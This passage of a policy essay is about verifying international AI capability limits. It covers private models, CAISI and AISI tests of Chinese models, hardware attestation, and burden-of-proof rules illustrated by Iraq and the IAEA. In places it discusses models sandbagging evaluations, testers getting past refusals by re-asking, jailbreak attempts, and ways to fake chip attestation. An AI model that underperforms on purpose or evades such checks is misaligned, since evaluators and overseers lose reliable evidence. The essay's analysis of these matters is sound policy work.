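American companies also have private models. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model, as described in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Outsiders learned of that model's ability because OpenAI chose to show it. In March METR had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to test, but Anthropic did not announce the model until April. An inspector who looked only at public models in March would have missed one of the year's largest jumps in hacking ability.

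These cases show that private models can be weeks or months ahead of public ones. A private Chinese model six months ahead of China's public ones would erase most or all of the lead in hacking that AISI measured for American models. But American developers also have private models ahead of their public ones, so the gap between the two countries' private models might be about the same as the gap between their public ones.

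In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian, a scholar at the AI governance research centre GovAI, warns against overestimating hidden Chinese strength. She argues that evaluations have consistently put Chinese models behind American ones, yet people in Washington keep imagining a Chinese advantage that benchmarks don't capture. She thinks this anxiety is more psychological than technical, and that no measured American lead would relieve it.

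She is probably right about the present, since Chinese companies gain customers and prestige by releasing their best work. An agreement would change that incentive, because a developer with a model above the limit could neither sell it nor show it to inspectors. The models that stayed private would then be the ones that broke the rules. Release dates wouldn't help inspectors much in finding them. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* relays a Reuters report that Z.ai had delayed its releases because it was short of advanced chips. A developer that was hiding a model could give the same explanation for a delay.

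### How states test foreign models

The American centre ran all the tests below under the name CAISI. It began as the AI Safety Institute under President Biden and became CAISI in 2025, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself* (Dinner, 2026) describes the order from President Trump that changed the vocabulary.

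NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists looking for backdoors and other covert behaviour in adversaries' systems among the centre's duties. It also says that the centre's national-security evaluations will focus on "demonstrable risks", and a demonstration gives a lower bound on what a model can do. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relays an October report that three senior officials would move from the centre to the White House. If they do, Beijing may find it harder to accept the centre's findings as technical judgements.

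The early tests compared Chinese models with American ones. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, from September 2025, put DeepSeek's models behind the American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. In November 2025 CAISI found that Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model at the time, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1.

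The test of DeepSeek V4 Pro in spring 2026 is the best documented. CAISI ran the weights on its own choice of cloud machines, with the settings DeepSeek recommends and the longest reasoning. To check for mistakes in its setup, it reproduced DeepSeek's published score on a set of hard science questions. It then ran nine benchmarks, two of them held back from the public, and combined the results with a formula from school examinations:

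$$p_{ij}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\delta_j)}}$$

The chance that a model solves a task depends on the gap between the model's ability and the task's difficulty. CAISI measures ability on a scale where each additional 200 points triples the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a typical task were about 12 times as high.

DeepSeek's own figures suggested that its model matched American models released only two months earlier. CAISI, which chose its benchmarks in advance, estimated that the model was eight months behind. DeepSeek had an incentive to make its model look strong, so CAISI didn't have to worry much about sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. Under a capability limit, a developer would have an incentive to make its model look weak, so reproducing the developer's own score would no longer be reassuring.

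In July 2026, AISI measured a lag of four to seven months for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, shorter than the six to ten months it had found for open-weight models in most of 2025. AISI didn't use the developers' own services. It allowed five attempts on each of 70 short tasks, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. DeepSeek V4 Pro sometimes refused, mostly on reverse engineering, and the testers got past this by asking again. CAISI reached a similar verdict on GLM-5.2, rating its hacking ability as close to that of Claude Opus 4.6. This agreement makes a gross error in the comparison less likely, but both teams used standard methods and could have missed the same things.

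AISI ran each model ten times on The Last Ones, the 32-step network attack, far fewer times than a rival could afford. At the developers' advertised prices, one full run cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. A rival with $1 million could afford roughly 22,000 runs with GLM-5.2 or 840,000 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

Testers had the least access in the most recent official test. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July, a week after Moonshot AI launched the model and four days before the company was due to publish the weights. The two institutes ran only a selection of tests because of "the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup". They switched off the safeguards on the American models they used for comparison, and Kimi K3's own safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks.

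Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target when tested on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser, while the best American models did so on an average of 20. Yet in one of ten runs it completed The Last Ones, an attack on a small, weakly defended network. This shows that the model can carry out such an attack without help, and its true success rate on this one could be as high as 39%. It would have been wrong to conclude from the Chrome failures that the model couldn't carry out a whole attack.

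| Test | How the testers ran the model | Main limits | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, DeepSeek V4 Pro | Weights, on cloud machines | One standard scaffold, up to 1 million weighted tokens on hacking tasks | About eight months behind overall |
| UK AISI, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Not through the developers' services | No tuning of methods to each model | Four to seven months behind on hacking |
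| UK AISI and CAISI, Kimi K3 | Hosted model, before the weights were due | A few tests only, labelled preliminary | Well below the best American models on hacking, above GLM-5.2 |

None of the evaluators claims to have found the upper limit of a model's abilities, and none reports fine-tuning a model to raise its hacking score. AISI says that its results don't predict whether later open-weight models will make the same jumps as Mythos Preview.

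The tested models are also no longer the newest. Tom's Hardware reported that by late November, Kimi K3.1 Pro was the top-rated Chinese model on one widely used index. NIST's mid-November news list showed no test of a Chinese model after Kimi K3, but it also omitted the GLM-5.2 assessment, so a later test may exist. On 20 November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) reported that American businesses already use Chinese open-weight models widely, that much of this use is hard to track, and that the models' behaviour and security can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss.

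### Proving which model a developer trained or ran

Several proposals would replace the statistical comparison of answers with evidence from the hardware. Scher and Thiergart suggest testing the rival's model inside a Trusted Execution Environment, a sealed part of a chip that runs only code both sides have approved and hides the data from both. The developer loads its weights, and the inspectors load their test questions. The chip computes a fingerprint of the weights and code and signs it with a secret key built into the hardware. Later, a chip that serves the public does the same. If the fingerprints match, both chips loaded the same model, and neither government had to reveal its weights or secret tests.

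The scheme depends on the chip's key staying secret. Scher and Thiergart warn that someone who extracted the key could fake the chip's location. A developer with the key could also sign for a model the chip wasn't running. Scher and Thiergart think simple versions will be available soon but that existing chips may not withstand an attack by a state. Baker and colleagues add that a government may distrust the chip's supplier. DeepSeek is moving to chips made by Huawei, and Washington would probably not trust a Huawei chip's signature.

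Inspectors could avoid that dependence by re-running a random sample of the recorded answers with the declared weights. If 1% of the recorded answers came from a different model, a sample of 299 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. But the same model can produce slightly different numbers on different machines. Inspectors would have to either eliminate that variation, which Baker and colleagues examine, or tolerate small mismatches, which could let a small change to the weights go undetected.

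A secure processor attached to an AI chip could also help to show how a developer made a model. Scher and Thiergart describe one that saves snapshots of the chip's memory, which inspectors can compare with the declared training run. In 2024 they thought researchers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. For now, though, a determined state could probably evade it, as it could the other technical methods.

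All of these methods authenticate only models that the developer has declared, because a secret model has no fingerprint on file. Baker and colleagues would look for undeclared work partly through whistleblowers and interviews, whose success depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. If each person who knew had a 1% chance of revealing it in a given year, independently of the others, a secret project with 200 staff would have about an 87% chance of being exposed within the year. A team of ten that gave a permitted model extra training in hacking would have about a 10% chance.

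## Who must prove what when absence cannot be shown

Inspectors may test a rival's model thoroughly, find nothing, and still be unable to show that it lacks a capability. A capability-limit agreement therefore needs a rule for what happens in that case. Without one, each government would interpret the evidence however suited it.

### Burden, standard and default

Lawyers divide a rule about who must prove what into three parts. The burden of proof determines who must produce the evidence, and the standard of proof determines how strong that evidence must be. The default is what everyone treats as true if the evidence falls short. In a criminal trial, the prosecution has the burden, the standard is proof beyond reasonable doubt, and the default is acquittal. For a new drug, the company that wants to sell it has the burden and must show in trials that the drug is safe and effective. If it can't,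 the drug stays off the market.

Negotiators can settle separately who does the testing, who bears the burden of proof, what standard the proof must meet, and what is presumed without it. For example, inspectors could do all the testing under an agreement that still presumes a model is over the limit until their tests clear it. But these choices affect one another. If a developer has to prove that its model is under the limit but any plausible report is enough, the burden of proof has little effect. If no existing test can meet the standard, the presumption decides every case.

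### Presumed present until disproved

Some industries already have to prove they are safe. After explosions on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain required offshore operators to write a safety case and get a regulator to accept it. In *Affirmative Safety* (2024), Wasil, Clymer and colleagues similarly argue that developers of high-risk AI systems should have to show that their work keeps risks below thresholds set by a regulator. Under their proposal, failing to find danger would not be enough.

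In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) apply this approach to capability tests. They would make developers list every assumption that connects a test result to a claim of safety, justify each one, and submit the list to outside experts. For an existing model, the assumptions are that the developer has thought of all the relevant ways to cause harm, that a model that fails the test tasks couldn't do the real ones, and that testers drew out the model's full ability. Claims about future models need seven assumptions, including that warning signs will appear early enough to act on. If the experts don't think the assumptions hold "with very high probability", Barnett and Thiergart say development of a high-risk system should stop.

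The main reason to put the burden of proof on developers is that they know the most about their models and can do the most to test them. Stelling and colleagues add that older industries learned from accidents how to be safe, whereas some AI accidents could be irreversible or global.

A very high standard combined with a default of stopping can amount to a ban. Barnett and Thiergart think many of the assumptions can't be justified at present, so their rule would halt any system risky enough to fall under it. They would accept that result. A government that wants AI development to continue would see the rule as a ban, even though it is written as a test.

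### Presumed absent until shown

Company policies commonly make the opposite presumption, that a capability is absent until tests show it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the policies of 12 developers. Amazon, for example, promises to apply safeguards when evaluations "demonstrate" that a model has crossed a critical threshold. This presumption gives a developer a reason to test badly unless it also promises to draw out a model's full ability. Amazon makes that promise, but five of the 12 developers don't.

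In *The Limits of Thresholds*, the Canadian AI company Cohere argues that scrutiny should be proportionate to risk, because rules that bring too many models under close scrutiny overwhelm regulators and leave developers no room to innovate. Cohere was writing about thresholds based on computing power, but a presumption of danger that covered every capable model would have the same effect.

Supporters of this view can also point out that tests sometimes exaggerate danger. Riegler and colleagues made 225 attempts to get past Claude Sonnet 4's safeguards. An automated judge scored 40% as successes, but a researcher who read those responses found no usable harmful content. The true figure may not be zero, because only one person read each response, and only once, and other automated graders rated 5% to 12% of the responses harmful. Still, a regulator who relied on the automated judge would have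 greatly overestimated the danger.

International law has a similar default. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that "restrictions upon the independence of States cannot therefore be presumed." A state that hasn't promised to limit its models has nothing to prove. If it has made that promise in a treaty, the treaty may or may not require it to prove that it is complying.

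### A decision with numbers

The better presumption depends on how good the test is and how costly each kind of mistake would be. Suppose an inspector starts with even odds that a model is over the limit, and uses a test that finds the capability 70% of the time when it is there and never raises a false alarm. If the test finds nothing, the probability that the capability is there anyway is

$$\frac{0.5\times 0.3}{0.5\times 0.3+0.5\times 1}\approx 23\%$$

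If the test finds the capability 95% of the time, a clean result leaves a 4.8% chance.

Suppose also that missing a breach is ten times as bad as falsely accusing a lawful developer. If the probability of a breach is $p$, the expected harm is $10p$ from clearing the model and $1-p$ from treating it as a breach. These are equal when $p$ is 1/11, or about 9.1%. The inspector should therefore presume that the model with the 70% test is over the limit and that the model with the 95% test is under it, although neither test found anything.

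More generally, if the odds before the test are $O$ and a missed breach costs $R$ times as much as a false accusation, a clean result clears the model only if the test's detection rate $q$ satisfies

$$q\;\geq\;1-\frac{1}{R\,O}$$

| Probability of a breach before testing | Missed breach costs 2 times as much | 10 times | 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | no test needed | 60% | 96% |
| 50% | 50% | 90% | 99% |
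| 80% | 87.5% | 97.5% | 99.75% |

The two states will disagree about how likely a breach is and how bad it would be to miss one. The state running the test will probably put both higher than its rival does. The two governments would find it easier to agree in advance on a required detection rate and a way to measure it. For a required rate of 90%, an inspector could be 95% confident that the test met it if the test had found the capability in all 29 independent reference models known to have it, provided that those models resembled the rival's.

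Better testing can change the presumption. A second test that also finds the capability 70% of the time would cut the remaining chance from 23% to 8.3%, enough to clear the model. This holds only if the two tests don't miss the capability for the same reason, so the second should use a different method and preferably a different team. Deliberate concealment makes the capability much harder to rule out. The auditing game's two successes in two attempts guarantee a detection rate of only 22%, which would leave a 44% chance that a concealing model had the capability.

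### Precaution inside the companies

Anthropic's earlier safety policy, which the company wrote, put the burden of proof on Anthropic. The company had to show that a model was unlikely to reach a dangerous threshold unless there were surprising advances in widely accessible ways of improving it after training. If it couldn't, it would act as though the model had passed the threshold. According to the forum post *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, which quotes the policy, staff had to make an "affirmative case" in a written report, and the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decided whether it was good enough.

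Anthropic used its precautionary approach in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards called AI Safety Level 3, which include better protection against theft of the model's weights and filters that block help with biological weapons. The threshold for these safeguards was the ability to significantly help people with basic scientific training make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company had not determined that the model crossed this threshold but could no longer rule it out. Claude Opus 4 had done clearly better than its predecessor on some of the tests, and some outside testers reported that it behaved unlike any model they had tried. Anthropic ruled out the need for the next level and reserved the right to remove the safeguards if further testing put the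 model below the threshold.

OpenAI has made several similar decisions. It treated ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and use other software, as "High" risk in biology and chemistry, though the *ChatGPT agent System Card* acknowledges that the company had no definitive evidence that the system reached that level. The *GPT-5* system card gives the same reasoning. In *Risky Business*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, praised the decision about ChatGPT agent as the kind of precaution other developers should copy.

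OpenAI's *GPT-5.2-Codex System Card* rates that model below High in hacking but predicts that others will soon reach that level. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* rates the next model High as a precaution, because OpenAI couldn't rule out that it had reached the level. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the newer model as the first that "hits" High, which makes the precaution sound like a finding. A company can correct such a mistake in its next post, but a government that made the same one about a rival's model could end up accusing the rival on the basis of a precaution.

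OpenAI later went from a presumption to a finding in less than a month. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out the top level, Critical, for its unreleased model Astra. A Critical model can, for example, find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and build working attacks on them without human help. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet its stricter security rules, and began monitoring the model's reasoning and actions wherever it worked as an agent.

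OpenAI rated Astra Critical on 1 September, and its *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but it might have seen those flaws in training, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. Astra did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In tests led by experts, it broke out of a well-defended browser and ran commands on the computer underneath. The presumption was needed only until someone produced these demonstrations.

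A single demonstration can confirm a presumption that a model has a capability, but no demonstration can refute one. A wrong presumption is therefore likely to stay unresolved, as when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 while still evaluating whether it needed the stricter safeguards. For this reason, Astra does not show that precautionary presumptions are usually right.

Anthropic (2026) reported that its precautions had worked inside the company but had not persuaded others. Its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing these tests is not strong evidence that the risk is high. It supported a long laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were ambiguous, and stronger models were available before the trial ended. It concluded that its own uncertainty made "a weak external case" for action across the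 industry. This is a warning for states, since a rival government has much less reason than Anthropic's own staff to accept a burdensome precaution on the basis of doubt.

### Iraq from 1991 to 2004

Iraq is the best-known case of a state that had to prove an absence. In April 1991, after the Gulf War, UN Security Council Resolution 687 required Iraq to declare its chemical and biological weapons, its missiles with a range above 150 kilometres and its material for nuclear weapons, and to let international inspectors remove them or supervise their destruction. The embargo on its exports would last until the Council agreed that Iraq had complied. The resolution put the burden of proof on Iraq and made sanctions the default, but it didn't specify how much evidence would be enough.

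Iraq then made its own case nearly impossible to prove. In the summer of 1991, it secretly destroyed much of its stock without inspectors present and kept poor records. It also lied, denying until July 1995 that it had a biological weapons programme. It admitted filling weapons with biological agents only after Hussein Kamel, who had run the weapons programmes, defected that August. Inspectors left in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes.

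In November 2002, Resolution 1441 gave Iraq a final opportunity to comply, and inspectors returned. They carried out more than 700 inspections at about 400 sites in under four months. They found missiles that slightly exceeded the permitted range and some empty chemical warheads, but no stocks of chemical or biological weapons. The records still had gaps. An Iraqi air force document suggested that the country had used 6,500 fewer chemical bombs in the 1980s than it had declared, and the missing bombs would have held about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent. Hans Blix, the chief inspector, told the Security Council on 14 February 2003 that "one must not jump to the conclusion that they exist", but that he couldn't exclude it.

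The American government did draw that conclusion. On 5 February, the Secretary of State, Colin Powell, reminded the Council that it had put the burden on Iraq, not on the inspectors. He also presented intelligence about hidden weapons, so the gaps in the records were not the only argument for war, but much of that intelligence turned out to be wrong. The United States and its allies invaded in March without another Council vote. The Iraq Survey Group, which they set up to find the weapons, reported in 2004 that it had found only a few old chemical munitions and that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991. It also concluded that Saddam Hussein had kept others uncertain about his weapons partly to deter Iran.

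Iraq's lies made suspicion reasonable. An observer who began 80% sure that Iraq had stocks, and who expected inspections to find any stocks 70% of the time, would still have been 55% sure after a clean result. A second clean result, from an independent round of the same quality, would have lowered that to 26%. On 7 March Blix estimated that the remaining disarmament tasks would take months, not years. But a probability that justifies more inspections may be far too low to justify a war, and Resolution 687 did not assign different consequences to different levels of doubt.

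A developer could easily put itself in Iraq's position. Suppose it trains a model above the limit, regrets it and deletes the weights. Inspectors who later find the training run in the computing records will ask where the model is, and the developer won't be able to prove that it kept no copy. An agreement should therefore require developers to keep their training records and to delete prohibited models only with inspectors present. Even then, inspectors would have to rely partly on the developer's security logs to rule out an earlier copy.

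### What the IAEA certifies

The International Atomic Energy Agency had made the opposite mistake in Iraq. In the 1980s, its inspectors accounted for the nuclear material that Iraq had declared, while Iraq ran a secret weapons programme. The agency responded with the Additional Protocol, which its board approved in 1997. States that accept it give inspectors more information and access to more places.

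For a state with both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and this protocol, the agency can draw what it calls the "broader conclusion", that all of the state's nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. It bases this on inspectors having found no indication that the state diverted declared material or had undeclared material or activities. If a state has only the safeguards agreement, the agency's conclusion covers only the declared material. The agency reviews its conclusions every year, and in recent years more than 70 states have received the broader one.

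When the agency can't prove an absence, it reports that it found no indication of a violation, and how much it can conclude depends on how much access the state gave. Under an AI agreement, inspectors could similarly certify that they found no indication of a capability above the limit. The certificate would specify the budget, the kind of access, and an expiry date, and the parties would agree to treat it as compliance.

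The form gives less assurance for AI. A secret nuclear programme tends to leave physical traces, such as uranium particles that inspectors can pick up on a cloth, but a hidden ability in a model may leave no trace that inspectors know how to find. An AI certificate should therefore also give the test's measured detection rate, so that nobody mistakes a weak test for a strong one.

### Honest developers and stronger states

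Presuming that a capability is present can punish honest developers. In the decision example, the model that passed the 70% test has a 77% chance of being lawful. If inspectors treat 100 such models as breaches, they will falsely accuse about 77 developers and catch about 23 violations. The example's assumptions still justify this, since under them 23 missed breaches would do three times as much harm as 77 false accusations. The falsely accused developers would disagree, and some would be in the same position as the makers of Yew, the honest but weak model in the auditing game.

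A presumption that nobody can rebut also removes the reward for complying. In March 1997, US Secretary of State Madeleine Albright said the United States did not agree that sanctions should end if Iraq met its weapons obligations. That gave Iraq less reason to be open about its weapons. A developer that inspectors will treat as a violator whatever they find has little reason not to build the prohibited model.

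The stronger party may abuse a presumption because it usually has better tests and more ways to punish. An episode in June 2026 shows how quickly a government can act on a disputed finding. As Riegler and colleagues recount, the United States used export controls to suspend foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic disabled them for all customers to comply. Anthropic believed the government was responding to a way around the models' safeguards, which essentially consisted of asking a model to read some code and fix its flaws. The company replied that the flaws seemed simple and that other public models could find them without a workaround. The government lifted the restriction on 30 June, after CAISI tested the safeguards and called them "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic is an American company, and a foreign one might wait much longer than three weeks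 for a reversal. An independent panel would be a better judge than either government.

Another problem is that if a capability is presumed absent, any developer over the limit will keep inspectors out. The European Commission faces less of this problem because, since August 2026, it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, request access to them, and restrict their sale if necessary, but no government has those powers over a rival's models.

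Presuming the capability present solves only part of this problem. If the only test available finds the capability 70% of the time, an honest developer in the decision example can't clear itself, so it has no reason to expose its weights or secrets to inspectors. Refusing inspection is therefore weak evidence of cheating, and should leave a model uncleared without counting as proof of a breach. Repeated refusal at a specific suspicious site is more serious. In 1993 North Korea refused to let the IAEA inspect two sites thought to hold nuclear waste, and the agency's board reported it to the Security Council for non-compliance.

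### Making the presumption less severe

An agreement can offer developers a lighter presumption in exchange for more access. The IAEA does this by reducing routine inspections at declared sites for states that have earned the broader conclusion. In the decision example, a developer whose model passed the 70% test could offer access that allowed a 95% test, and a clean result would then clear the model. The agreement should list in advance the access inspectors need for the stronger test, so they can't keep asking for more. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often replace technical checks that aren't ready, and also expect international agreements on AI to need substantial political will.

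Consequences can also depend on the strength of the evidence. At a 23% chance of a breach, inspectors might ask the developer to delay release and accept another test, but they shouldn't accuse it in public without a demonstrated success above the limit. The American government chose a middle option in June, when it restored access to the two Anthropic models on conditions that included reporting malicious activity. Such measures harm an honest developer less than a finding of breach does, so it is more reasonable to impose them when doubt about its compliance is modest.

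A presumption of breach should have an expiry date, just as a clearance does. Otherwise a government could keep a rival under suspicion indefinitely without doing any more tests. For example, if inspectors have had the access they asked for and found nothing after 90 days, the developer might get a provisional clearance. The 90-day count would have to pause whenever the developer refused access, because otherwise a violator could wait out the period.

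Developers can avoid most disputes by staying well below the limit. Stelling and colleagues recommend safety margins in companies' own thresholds because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly. A margin also lowers the probability of a breach that inspectors should assume before testing. In the decision example, if they have good reasons independent of the test to put that probability at 20% instead of 50%, a detection rate of 60% instead of 90% is enough to clear the model. The developer gives up some capability, so companies competing at the limit will be the least willing to accept a margin.
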